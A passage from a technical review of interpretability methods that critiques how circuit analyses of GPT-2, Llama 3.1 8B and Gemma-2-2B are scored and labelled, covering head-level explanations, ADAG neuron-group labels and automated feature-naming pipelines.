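Mahale scored the writer model's explanations at 99% for quality and the template's at 60%, and reports this as a 66% improvement. Each explanation could earn one point each for naming specific heads, giving actual attention percentages, and naming the prediction, the indirect object and the subject. The prediction and the indirect object are the same word in these prompts, so writing "Mary" earns two points.

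The template lost two points because it gave no percentage and didn't mention John. Mahale's description of the template includes a slot for the percentage, but the sample sentence has "high attention" there instead. Giving the percentage would have raised the score to 80%, and adding the subject's name would have raised it to 100%, without a writer model.

A false explanation could also score 100%. Suppose a sentence attributed the choice of "Mary" to L10H7 and gave that head's correct attention percentages for both names. It would earn all five points, even though L10H7 is a negative name mover, which makes the model less likely to predict the name it attends to.

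The study's emphasis on attention percentages is odd, because Mahale criticises earlier explanation methods for relying on attention weights that may not reflect causes. The percentage happens to be informative for L9H9. Wang and colleagues found that the more strongly a name mover attends to a name, the more it raises that name's score, with a correlation above 0.81. But a reader would need their experiments to know this, since the 66.5% doesn't show it.

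The comparison shows that a language model can put supplied names and numbers into a readable sentence, but not that this sentence describes the mechanism better than a template does. Mahale lists the lack of human ratings of the explanations as a limitation.

### Random heads do almost as well

The study's other scores concern causes. Mahale adapted them from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations that highlight the important words in a text. In the original version, as *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes it, sufficiency is the change in a model's confidence when it sees only the highlighted words, and comprehensiveness is the change when it sees only the other words. Mahale replaced words with heads and redefined sufficiency so that higher is better:

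sufficiency = (sum of the cited heads' contributions) / LD_clean

comprehensiveness = 1 − LD_ablated / LD_clean

F1 = 2 × sufficiency × comprehensiveness / (sufficiency + comprehensiveness)

LD_ablated is the logit difference after switching off the cited heads. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is low if either score is low.

| Heads | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
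| Six chosen by patching | 100.0% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| Six chosen at random | 46.7% | 28.8% | 35.6% |
| Chosen by attention | 16.7% | 26.6% | 20.6% |

F1 is about 0.36 for both the heads chosen by patching (2 × 1.00 × 0.22 / 1.22) and the random heads (2 × 0.467 × 0.288 / 0.755).

Mahale emphasises that the heads chosen by activation patching beat the attention-based ones by 75% on F1. They beat randomly chosen heads by only about 1%. The two scores that F1 combines tend to rise as an explanation cites more heads, and an explanation citing all 144 could score close to 100% on each. Only a comparison with a random set of the same size therefore shows how much the choice of heads contributed.

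The comprehensiveness result is more troubling. Switching off the six heads that were supposed to explain the answer lowers the average logit difference from 3.36 to about 2.62, but switching off random heads lowers it further, to about 2.39.

The gap could be due to chance or to the way the heads were switched off. Mahale doesn't report how many random sets were drawn or how much their scores varied, and one set might have included an unusually important head. The paper also doesn't specify how the heads were switched off. Setting a head's output to zero can disrupt later parts of the model that rely on its usual output, whatever the task. Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way and used average outputs instead. Repeating the comparison with many random sets and average outputs would show whether the gap is real.

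Mahale calculated these scores for a fixed set of six heads, so even good scores would have evaluated only that set. They would stay the same whatever the writer model wrote. The sample sentence cites only L9H9. Wang and colleagues lost just 5% when they removed that head and the two other main name movers together, so comprehensiveness for the sentence itself would probably be far below 22%.

### How 61.4% became 100%

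Mahale reports that the six heads account for 61.4% of the logit difference and also that they fully account for the prediction. The most likely explanation is that the two figures have different denominators. The 61.4% is a fraction of the distance between the original and corrupted prompts, 6.89, while the sufficiency formula divides by the original logit difference alone, 3.36. If each head's contribution is its effect converted back into logits, the six contribute 0.614 × 6.89 = 4.23, which is 126% of 3.36. Capping the score at 100% would then give the published figure and explain why sufficiency had a standard deviation of 0.0 across 50 prompts. This is a reconstruction, as the paper doesn't mention a cap.

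According to Mahale's documentation for Glassbox, a software package based on the study, the 100% instead came from switching off every head outside the circuit and measuring what was left. This test is stricter than adding up contributions, but it isn't the formula in the paper. It would also make the result surprising, because the full 26-head circuit found by Wang and colleagues recovered only 87% of the model's performance.

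The six random heads had a reported sufficiency of 46.7%. If the effects of all 144 heads add up to 100%, six random heads should supply about 4% on average, or about 9% after changing the denominator. Either the draw happened to include heads with unusually large effects, or the score measures something easier to satisfy than the formula suggests.

These details matter in practice because Glassbox now uses F1 to grade models in draft documentation for the EU's AI Act. One sample headline reads "Circuit Grade: Good (F1 = 0.73)" and includes the claim that the result meets an accuracy threshold in the Act. Elsewhere in the documentation, Mahale notes that no EU body has endorsed these thresholds. For these summaries, Mahale went back to templates, so the package writes them with fixed rules and no language model.

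### Backup heads and other reasons for a low score

Mahale attributes the combination of high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness to backup heads. On this view, the six heads are enough to produce "Mary", but other heads can produce it when those six are removed. The earlier finding that GPT-2 small performs almost as well without its main name movers makes this plausible. Backup heads might also explain the random baseline, if the random heads happened to have no backups.

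Mahale tested this idea in one small test by adding L10H10, a top contributor in many of the prompts with low comprehensiveness, to the six heads. F1 fell from 36.0% to 34.4%, which means comprehensiveness fell from 22.0% to about 21% if sufficiency stayed at 100%. Mahale takes this as confirmation of redundancy. But if L10H10 had been compensating for the other heads, removing it along with them should have done more damage, not slightly less. With several backups available, removing one may be too little to matter. A better test would remove all the known backups together.

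Comprehensiveness varied widely between prompts. It was below 15% for 34% of them, or 17 prompts, and above 25% for another 36%. Mahale sorts the reasons for low scores into three categories:

- **Distributed computation:** many heads contribute moderately and no small group dominates.
- **Missing cited head:** an important head for that prompt is not among the fixed six. L10H10 appears in 82% of the low-scoring cases.
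- **Redundant head activity:** a head is active, but citing it doesn't increase the damage from removal.

The 82% is hard to interpret without the corresponding figure for the high-scoring prompts, which Mahale doesn't give. The three categories also all concern the choice of heads, so a sentence that gives the wrong function for a head, as the sample sentence does for L9H9, falls into none of them.

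GPT-2's confidence in its answer had almost no correlation with comprehensiveness (0.009). With only 50 prompts, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.27 to 0.29, so the study rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one. Mahale concludes that users can't judge an explanation by the model's confidence and that systems should report comprehensiveness alongside each explanation. That's good advice, especially if the score covers only the parts that the explanation names.

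Mahale acknowledges that the study covers one task and one small model, and that it uses the same six heads for every prompt, based on averages over the dataset rather than what mattered on each prompt. The second limitation affects every sentence, because a writer model may combine a head chosen for its average importance with an attention percentage from one prompt, and the result will read as an explanation of that prompt.

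### Patching as a test of the explanation

In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) used activation patching to test explanations rather than to supply their content. The target models explained their own answers, without a separate writer model.

A model first answered a question and then explained the answer. The researchers replaced key words in the question so that a different answer became correct, and restored the model's original internal states one token and one layer at a time. This gave them a table of how much each state mattered for the answer. They made a second table for the words of the explanation and compared the two:

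causal faithfulness = 1 − cosine distance between the tables.

A score of 1 means the same states mattered in the same proportions for both, and a score near 0 means the two patterns are unrelated.

The tests covered six Gemma-2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and used three sets of questions. Average scores ranged from −0.06 to 0.51, and models trained to follow instructions generally did better than the others. One question asked what kind of parents make the happiest child. The 2-billion-parameter chat model chose "parents" and explained that parents provide love, care and upbringing, which scored −0.06 despite reading well enough. The 9-billion-parameter chat model chose "loving couple", gave a similar explanation about emotional support, and scored 0.72.

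Explanations that GPT-4o, the judge model, rated as more plausible also tended to score higher on causal faithfulness, though Yeo and colleagues advise caution because the sample was small. Larger models also did better on both measures, so the correlation doesn't mean that a reader can tell which of a given model's explanations are faithful by how convincing they sound.

This method has an advantage over Mahale's scores because it tests the explanation the model wrote. But it tests whether similar internal states produced the answer and the explanation, and the states that produced the answer could also produce a false explanation. Mahale hopes to add this kind of measure in future work. It won't transfer directly when a separate model writes the sentence, because GPT-2 then has no second table to compare. Researchers would instead have to turn the sentence into predictions about GPT-2,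 for example that switching off L9H9 makes "Mary" less likely or that L9H9 still finds the recipient without the S-inhibition heads.

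## ADAG: descriptions of neuron groups in Llama 3.1 8B

ADAG, short for "automatically describing attribution graphs", automates much more of the work than Mahale's method, which ranked attention heads and gave a writer model a few facts about the top six. ADAG traces which parts of the target model mattered for a set of prompts, sorts them into groups, and uses language models to describe and name every group. Aryaman Arora, Zhengxuan Wu, Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann released it in April 2026 and tested it mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta with eight billion parameters. They also switched the groups off and published the results, so readers can compare the names with what the groups do.

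### Neurons as nodes

The nodes in an ADAG graph are single MLP neurons rather than transcoder features. Neurons are harder to interpret, but earlier in 2026 the same four researchers had argued that they work well enough for tracing circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied subject-verb agreement, where a model has to follow "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and without them the preference nearly vanished. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no more compact.

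Neurons are parts of the target model itself, so the graph needs no error nodes, but selecting neurons still loses information. For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues kept 257 neurons that each supplied at least 0.5% of the combined score of the most likely outputs. They then picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin".

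The six groups matched the ones in Haiku. They found this striking, but it's less so because they chose the 23 neurons based on their descriptions and set aside the other 234. Some of the chosen neurons also fit their groups only loosely. One in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in "say Austin" promotes words ending in "un". Still, amplifying or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six, so these neurons clearly mattered. ADAG replaces the hand-picking with a procedure that covers all the traced neurons.

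### Two profiles for each neuron

Most neuron descriptions are based on the text passages that activate the neuron most strongly. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct this way. They noticed that a neuron that strongly influences an answer is sometimes only moderately active, so its description may not cover the relevant behaviour. Such descriptions also leave out the neuron's effect on the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that combining descriptions of inputs and outputs gave more faithful results than either alone.

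ADAG therefore calculates two profiles. The first measures how much each token of the prompt drives a neuron:

input attribution of token t to neuron n = Σ_d e_d(t) × ∂a(n)/∂e_d(t)

Here e(t) is the list of numbers that represents the token as it enters the model, and a(n) is the neuron's activation. The derivative is how fast the activation changes as one of those numbers increases. Multiplying each number by its derivative and adding up the results gives the part of the activation that came from that token.

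The second profile measures how much the neuron pushes each candidate output up or down:

output contribution of neuron n to token k = a(n) × ∂y(k)/∂a(n)

Here y(k) is the raw score of candidate k. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4, and each unit of activation raises the score of "Austin" by 0.5 and lowers the score of "Dallas" by 0.1. The neuron then contributes +2 to "Austin" and −0.4 to "Dallas". The derivatives come from a linear copy of the model, made in much the same way as the one for Anthropic's graphs.

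In later layers, most of the input attribution goes to a start-of-text marker with no content. ADAG leaves this marker out of the profiles, so the descriptions of what drives many late neurons cover less than half of their input attribution.

To group neurons, a program scores each pair on how similar their inputs are and how similar their outputs are. It combines the two scores with a harmonic mean and applies a standard clustering method. Of the options the researchers compared, this one was least likely to group neurons that promote an output with neurons that suppress it. The researchers set the number of groups themselves: 64 for questions about state capitals, 20 for a study of harmful medical advice and 256 for addition.

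### Twenty drafts and a short label

A language model called the explainer reads examples with the most influential words marked and drafts several descriptions of what drives a group of neurons. A second model, the simulator, predicts the group's scores from each description separately. ADAG keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the real scores. It repeats the process for outputs, where the explainer reads a list of possible next tokens, each with a contribution from −10 to 10. OpenAI scored its descriptions of GPT-2 neurons in much the same way.

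A third model then reads the winning descriptions for all the groups and gives each group a label of one to three words. Its instructions are to make the labels specific and distinct, and to avoid vague words such as "recall" and "response". For a group that suppresses something, it writes a label such as "not[southern capitals]". Its input doesn't include the graph's edges or any intervention results.

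A winning description may not make much sense. One winner in the capitals study mentions "common geographical features or possessive exclusivity", and another starts with the non-word "mustacheardownloader". Choi and colleagues, whose simulator ADAG uses for inputs, had warned that the simulator, which they trained on machine-written descriptions, could learn to extract information from phrases that people can't interpret.

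Correlation also tends to favour broad descriptions. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A description that mentions only "stop" could still score well, because the simulator would be right every time the feature was active. This is a particular risk in the capitals study, where every prompt asks the same question about a different city.

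The labels are unstable. The ADAG paper prints two sets of labels for what appear to be the same 64 groups. Some pairs are near-synonyms, such as "Dallas Texas" and "Texas Dallas", but others would give a reader different ideas of what the group does. Group 0 is labeled "western state capitals" in one list and "Montana capitals" in the other, and group 32 is labeled both "not[two-word city capitals]" and "not[western capitals]".

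### A comparison with one expert

The researchers tested the descriptions on eight hand-made groups for the Dallas question. An expert wrote descriptions from the same examples given to the explainer, and the simulator scored both sets. The table gives the correlation between predicted and real scores, rounded to two decimal places.

| Group | Inputs: expert | Inputs: model | Outputs: expert | Outputs: model |
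|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| capital | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| location | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| state | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| say a capital | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| say a location | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

On average, the model's descriptions scored about the same as the expert's on inputs (0.774 against 0.779) and much higher on outputs (0.812 against 0.648). However, the expert scored higher on inputs for all three "say" groups, which act directly on the answer and would matter a great deal in a narrative.

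The comparison favours the model, because its entry for each group is the best of 20 descriptions, chosen by the same score that the table reports. If all 20 were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.09, the best would still score about 0.17 above the average, which is roughly the model's whole lead on outputs. Picking the best description is a legitimate part of the method, and some of the variation surely reflects real differences in quality, but measuring how much would require scoring the chosen descriptions again on new examples.

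Choi and colleagues ran a fairer version of this test on 100 single neurons. Their expert could also check several descriptions with the simulator, and wrote about three per neuron. The researchers then scored the best description from each side on text that hadn't been used to choose it. The model averaged 0.61 and the expert 0.55. With a general-purpose simulator instead of the fine-tuned one, the scores were 0.38 and 0.34. So a model can outscore an expert even on new text, although here too it had 25 attempts per neuron.

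Both studies measure how well another language model can predict numbers from a description. A description can score well on this and still mislead a person about what a neuron group does, so the interventions matter more.

### Switching off groups in the capitals circuit

The researchers ran the whole pipeline on 50 questions about state capitals and then set the neurons in one group at a time to zero. On the Dallas question, the unaltered model gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%.

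Three results fit the labels well. Switching off "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top output, at 93.4%, as one would expect if the model still represents the state but no longer favors naming a capital. Switching off "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. "Austin" was still the top answer, so information about the city must also reach the output in other ways. Switching off "not[southern capitals]" raised "Austin" slightly, to 98.4%.

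Of the 25 groups that the paper lists for this question, 21 changed the probability of "Austin" by less than two percentage points. The main figure of the circuit shows only the 50 strongest edges between groups and omits any group with none of these edges, so many of the weak groups don't appear in it. The appendix has the complete version, in which many of them are named after other states.

A group with little effect alone may still be important if, like the name movers in GPT-2, it has backups. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that chat models adopt, reports that switching off single features already known to be tied to a behaviour rarely changed that behaviour. The researchers amplified and suppressed features instead, though they note that this pushes a model into states it doesn't normally reach. Setting neurons to zero can do that too.

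In the extreme case of addition, the researchers traced how Llama computes 18 + 24 and found that switching off any group or doubling its activity left 42 as the top answer. Earlier work had found that this model adds by combining many rules of thumb, which would explain the result. Some of the smaller effects did fit the labels. For instance, switching off the group labeled "correct even operand sums" brought the odd numbers 41 and 43 into the likely answers, with probabilities of 2.8% and 1.5%.

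The ADAG paper calls the capitals labels accurate, but its tables for two other questions show more mixed results. On a question with the answer Sacramento, switching off "capital city first token" again produced the state, with "California" at 87.1%. But switching off "Los Angeles California" left "Sacramento" at 89.1%, only about five points below its level with groups that barely matter switched off. The step from state to capital shows up on both this question and the Dallas one, but the step from city to state is clear only on the Dallas one.

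The model seems to get a question whose answer is Atlanta wrong by default. With the least important groups switched off, it gave "Georgia" a probability of about 63% and "Atlanta" about 34%. Switching off the group labeled "state name bias" made "Atlanta" the top answer, at 43.6%. This is good evidence for the label, which correctly predicts how to fix the mistake.

The label "not[direct capital answers]" does worse on the same question. Removing a group that suppresses capitals should help "Atlanta", but its probability fell to 15.9%. The group's longer description accounts for the drop, because it includes suppression of state names as well as capitals. Removing the group apparently helped "Georgia" more than "Atlanta". The description was correct, but the model that shortened it into a label left out the state names.

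The opposite problem appeared when the researchers ran ADAG on Qwen3 32B, a larger model from Alibaba. One group in its Dallas circuit had the label "Sacramento S-capitals", but switching it off cut "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1%. The researchers describe it as a broad group for capitals. A writer model with only the label would probably have left the group out of an explanation about Texas.

### Labels against interventions on harmful advice

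The other case study starts from a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to recommend taking pills without checking what they are. The researchers traced the circuits for more than 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. They then switched off or doubled each group on the original prompt and generated 50 responses each time. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each response was harmful and whether it was coherent.

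Without intervention, 28% of responses were harmful. An earlier study of the same prompt found 5.5% using a different judge model and instructions, so the absolute figures depend heavily on the grading.

| Label | Harmful when off | Harmful when doubled | Does the effect fit the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% | Yes |
| cautious medication hedging | 54% | 26% | Yes |
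| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% | No, reversed when off |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% | No, reversed when off |
| safety refusal trigger | 28% | 66% | No, reversed when doubled |
| urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% | The label predicts no clear effect |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% | The label predicts no clear effect |

"Pills safety redirect" is the best match. It responds to the word "pills", and without it most responses became harmful. Incoherent responses also rose from 5% to 21%, so the intervention did some general damage.

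Without the group labeled "Medication safety deflection", none of the 50 responses was harmful or incoherent, although the label suggests that the group helps the model avoid giving dangerous advice. Only this intervention revealed the problem with the label. The graphs alone would have supported it, because the group contributed more on prompt variants that produced fewer harmful answers (a correlation of −0.57).

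The label is also ambiguous. It could mean deflecting a question for the sake of safety or deflecting concerns about safety. The second meaning would fit the result, but the label would also fit the opposite result, so it isn't much use as a prediction.

The researchers concluded that the group labelled "Urgent medication reminders" probably handles general instruction-following, because it acts mainly at the last position before the response. The labelling procedure makes overly specific labels like this likely. Every prompt in the study was about pills, so a group that helps the model answer any request would appear only in connection with pills. The instructions to be specific and distinctive would also steer the labelling model away from a general name. In the main text, the researchers call the same group "medical pronouns".

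The label "ridiculous-to-introductory" accurately names one of the group's triggers, the word "ridiculous" in the prompt. But a reader couldn't guess from it that doubling the group would raise harmful answers to 90%, which is the main thing they would want to know in a safety investigation.

Even cases where the label and effect agree need caution. Doubling a group raised the harmful share above the 28% baseline for 17 of the 20 groups, including several with labels about caution or refusal. Perhaps almost any disturbance weakens the model's safety training, or perhaps the baseline, which comes from only 50 responses, was low by chance. Either way, a modest rise is weak evidence for a particular label. A larger baseline sample and tests on random groups of neurons would show how much of the rise is unrelated to the group chosen. Neither explanation can account for the largest effects, such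 as harmful shares of 88%, 90% and 0%.

Features chosen without interventions can fail in a similar way. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents had to find a feature for Portuguese inside a Gemma model. Several agents, including ones running Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, submitted features based on their activations. When the researchers amplified those features, the model's answers to six test prompts showed no sign of Portuguese. Three other agents found the feature that an expert had chosen, and amplifying it switched the answers to fluent Portuguese.

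### The story that ADAG leaves out

ADAG produces a diagram with labeled boxes and weighted arrows, not a narrative, so the reader has to work out how the model reached its answer. Choi and colleagues said their own neuron descriptions covered "the what, not the how". ADAG's arrows add some information about the how, but its text still describes one group of neurons at a time.

ADAG doesn't describe the whole chain, which avoids some errors. But a reader who sees an arrow from "Dallas Texas" to "capital city first token" will probably infer the familiar two-step explanation, which the published tests don't fully support. They measured how each group affected the final answer, but not whether switching off one group reduced activity in the next.

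ADAG's grouping makes the narrative harder to test. Arora and colleagues put Dallas and Texas in separate groups when they sorted neurons by hand, but ADAG merged the two. The step from city to state, which made the question interesting, now happens inside a single group. Switching off that group removes both the city and the state, so we can't tell from the result whether one led to the other.

The ADAG paper argues that interpretability will need language models however good tracing becomes. Even if researchers could break a model down into perfectly clean parts, they would still have to describe the resulting mechanism in words people understand. The paper mentions the alternative of training a language model to translate internal activity directly into text, but that also relies on language models.

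The strongest support for this view is the number of neurons to describe. The expert in the study by Choi and colleagues needed about 3.6 minutes per neuron, so describing every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B would take one person more than 27,000 hours. The automated method cost about five cents per neuron. A fixed template could turn numbers into sentences just as cheaply, but it couldn't name a pattern that nobody had anticipated. ADAG's results also show how much can go wrong in naming, since the three-word label "not[direct capital answers]" was misleading even though the calculations behind it and its longer description were sound.

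## Labels by prompt and labels by rule on Gemma-2-2B graphs

The steps of a narrative need names before anyone can write it, and the choice of names determines much of what it says. *ADAG* groups neurons by their attribution scores and names the groups afterwards. Two other pipelines, both tested on Gemma-2-2B, work on transcoder features. Patel and colleagues have a language model read a description of every feature and sort the features into named supernodes. Birardi and Paulo run each feature on a few extra prompts and use fixed rules to turn its responses into a name. A writer model could use the names from either pipeline, though neither writes a narrative itself.

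### Sorting descriptions in three phases

In the first pipeline, GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, does all the labelling. It describes each feature from five passages that strongly activate it and from the output tokens it most promotes and suppresses. It then sorts the descriptions in three phases:

1. It reads the 50 most influential features and proposes named groups.
2. It reads the rest in batches of 50 and puts each feature in an existing group, a new group or no group.
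3. It cleans up the result by merging, renaming and dropping groups.

This costs about five cents for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with around 585.

Patel and colleagues tested the pipeline on 100 two-step questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about other countries. In 97 of them, the pipeline produced a group for the intermediate state or country. They checked the other three by hand. In two, the pruned graph contained the right features but the pipeline had left them ungrouped. In the third, the graph had no such features. GPT-5 mini could have guessed the missing place from the question, so the absence of an invented group there is mildly reassuring.

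The researchers also found that switching a group off lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling its activity raised it. This held for questions Gemma got right and ones it got wrong. The groups therefore affect the output, and a "Texas" group can be present even when the two-step route fails to produce the answer.

### Scores against human groups

For a comparison with people, Patel and colleagues used 15 graphs that Hanna and colleagues had annotated by hand. A judge model read a description of each group and took two tests. In one, it had to pick the group's feature from ten feature descriptions. In the other, it had to pick which five of ten passages activated features in the group.

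| Grouping | Features grouped per graph | Correct feature (chance 10%) | Correct passages (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 34 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 27 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, all features | 208 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The passage test is a tie. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, the human groups came out slightly ahead, at 72.0% against 70.9%.

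The pipeline's large lead on the feature test is probably due partly to the test's design. The wrong options were drawn from ungrouped features. Human annotators grouped about 34 features and left hundreds ungrouped, so the wrong options for a human "Texas" group could include other Texas features. The full pipeline had already grouped most of those, so its wrong options were easier to rule out. That would explain why its score stayed between 81% and 83% when it grouped only the top 50 to 200 features but rose to 93% when it grouped them all. The pipeline also builds its groups by comparing descriptions, which is close to what the judge does in the test.

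Groups can score well even when few of them name a mechanism, as happened with addition. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Haiku adds numbers by two parallel routes, one that works out the last digit exactly and one that estimates the size of the result. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition prompts and got 1,885 groups. A language model classified only 12 of them as naming any arithmetic mechanism. About two-thirds named tokens in the prompt, such as particular digits, and others had labels like "year digits" or "plus as 'at least'". Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the passage test.

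The researchers conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything about the computation, and they call the labels too coarse. It's unclear how much better a language model could do from the same evidence, because the passages that activate an addition feature most strongly may be full of dates and prices.

### Instructions that tidy the story

Patel and colleagues published their full instructions to GPT-5 mini. The stated goal is a "cohesive attribution graph that highlights the main intent and meaning of the prompt". That's reasonable for a diagram, but the prompt's meaning is different from the model's computation, and several of the detailed instructions favour meaning over computation.

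GPT-5 mini is instructed to prefer names that make the graph easy to read over names that classify features neatly, to use at most five words per name, and to merge two groups of the same kind if keeping them apart wouldn't help a reader. The earlier instructions for describing features forbid hedging and call for including any place or person that recurs in the passages, even in a minority of them. A feature that responds to Dallas in two passages out of five could therefore have "Dallas" in its label, with no sign that the other three were about something else.

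GPT-5 mini must also drop grammatical features, such as those for "is" and "of", although they may carry much of the influence. But three of the 15 human-annotated graphs are about grammar itself, specifically subject-verb agreement, as in "The keys on the cabinet". The general instructions make an exception for such prompts, while the first phase adds a "hard rule" against grammatical groups under any circumstances. None of the paper's eight side-by-side examples uses an agreement prompt, so readers can't see how GPT-5 mini resolved the conflict.

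The treatment of double meanings is more worrying. One feature in the Dallas graph responds to "capital" in the financial sense. Under the instructions, each word in a prompt is taken to have one active sense, and GPT-5 mini merges groups for any other sense under a name like "capital (general)". The finished graph no longer shows that Gemma was partly responding to the financial sense, which is the sort of thing people study graphs to find out.

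The researchers give GPT-5 mini the prompt and Gemma's three most likely next tokens in every phase. It can infer that Texas is the expected middle step from "Dallas" in the question and "Austin" among the predictions, without reading any descriptions. The researchers guard against this by requiring names to come from the descriptions. But GPT-5 mini also chooses which groups to keep, and it is instructed to drop those with no clear connection to the expected reasoning or the predicted output. If Gemma had reached "Austin" through unexpected steps, the features for those steps would be the most likely to be dropped. A simple check would be to show GPT-5 mini the same features with a false prediction, such as "Houston", and see whether the groups change.

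Other instructions preserve some of the graphs' complexity by requiring GPT-5 mini to keep groups for competing answers and forbidding it to merge features that suppress a word with features that represent it. It is also allowed to leave features out, and in the two-step graphs it left out about 40% of them. When the researchers applied the pipeline to Gemma's raw neurons instead of transcoder features, it left out 78%, and the "Vermont" group disappeared for a question about Burlington. A narrative should report how much influence the omitted features and neurons have, but the paper gives only their number.

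Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the pipeline ignores the graph's edges and each feature's layer and position in the prompt. A Texas feature active on the word "Dallas" and another active on the final "is" can have identical descriptions and end up in one group, although the first may help cause the second. The instructions ask for groups that "feel connected" to each other, but without the edges GPT-5 mini can judge this only by meaning. A writer model given only the names would face the same problem, and would probably put them in the order in which a person would reason.

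### From 1,000 Wikipedia graphs to two

Cheap labels make it possible to search for interesting graphs instead of choosing prompts by hand. Patel and colleagues took 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia, all of which Gemma continued with the correct word at a probability of no more than 80%. After the pipeline had annotated the graphs, GPT-5.4 rated each one from 1 to 10 on five qualities:

- a hidden intermediate concept or chain of steps
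- several computations running in parallel
- concepts more abstract than the words of the prompt
- an unexpected mechanism
- any other interesting structure

The researchers used the ratings to pick ten graphs for manual review and found two of them interesting. The annotation would have cost around $50, at about five cents a graph, and would have taken a person at least 1,000 hours.

One of the two graphs was for the prompt "Internationally, La Maison en Petits Cubes won the Academy Award for Best", which Gemma completed with "Animated". It had separate groups for several award categories, which suggests that Gemma was processing these options in parallel. The other graph was for "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continued with "Fork". It contained many features for rivers and streams, although the prompt doesn't mention water. When the researchers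 let Gemma continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest that the river features reflect planning.

Selecting graphs this way favours good stories over true ones. GPT-5.4 rated groups and descriptions, not interventions. It was told to give high marks for a route that a knowledgeable person wouldn't expect, and a wrong label is often unexpected. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of the 1,000 graphs contain a hidden step and 8 of those get top marks. If labelling mistakes make 2% of the other 990 look equally good, about 20 more graphs get top marks, and most of the top-rated graphs are mistakes. The problem gets worse as the search gets larger and real discoveries get rarer. Reviewing a random sample of graphs alongside the top ten would show how much the ratings help.

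### Was "North Fork" planned?

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that finding a future word inside a model isn't enough to show planning. A model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 has a predictable future and needs no plan. They set two conditions for an internal representation of a planned word or concept:

- **Forward planning:** it causes the model to produce that word or concept later than the very next token.
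- **Backward planning:** it causes the model to choose earlier words that make way for it.

"The capital of Texas is Austin" is their example of meeting only the first condition. A model may already represent Austin when it processes "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from outputting "Austin". But it would have output "is" even without that representation, so it didn't choose "is" to prepare for the answer.

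Hanna and Ameisen tested both conditions on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, a model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the next word is "accountant". Switching off the accountant features made "an" less likely. On examples that a model had got wrong, multiplying these features by five made "an" more likely, while multiplying random features didn't help. The effect was much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so the accountant features promoted "an" at least partly through other features.

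Rhyming couplets gave a different result. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models end the second line on the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme fit it no better than the words in the original line did. A model can therefore appear to have planned the last word of a line while doing little or nothing to prepare for it.

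The published evidence for "North Fork" meets neither condition. Forward planning would require that suppressing the river features at "North" removes "River" from the continuation, and backward planning would require that it makes "Fork" less likely. The graph offers some support for backward planning, since pruning keeps only features that influence the prediction. But a fork is a branch of a river, so Gemma may simply need river features to predict "Fork", just as it needs basketball features to predict "basketball". It might then write "River" only because "Fork of the Flathead" is already in the text. To distinguish this from planning, researchers could keep those words in place, suppress the earlier river features and see whether Gemma still writes "River".

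Patel and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection. They treat circuit tracing as a way to generate hypotheses and note that Lindsey and colleagues' finding about planning in poetry also needed dedicated follow-up work. This is a fair defence of a $50 search. But the value of such a search depends on how many of its hypotheses survive testing, and Patel and colleagues report no interventions on either of the two.

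### Names from fixed rules

Birardi and Paulo rely less on a language model's judgement. They use one to pick out the concepts in a prompt and write roughly five probe prompts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". A program then measures every feature on every probe.

The probes can resolve ambiguities that remain after looking at one prompt. On the Dallas prompt, one feature in layer 20 is most active on the final "is", so it might just detect that word. On the probes, it also responds to "the" and "as", and it is most active on the word right before "capital". The program names it "Say (capital)".

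The program goes through the following rules in order and applies the first one that fits.

| Pattern across the probes | Type of name |
|---|---|
| The peak falls on one word only, in at least 80% of probes | The word itself, such as "Texas" |
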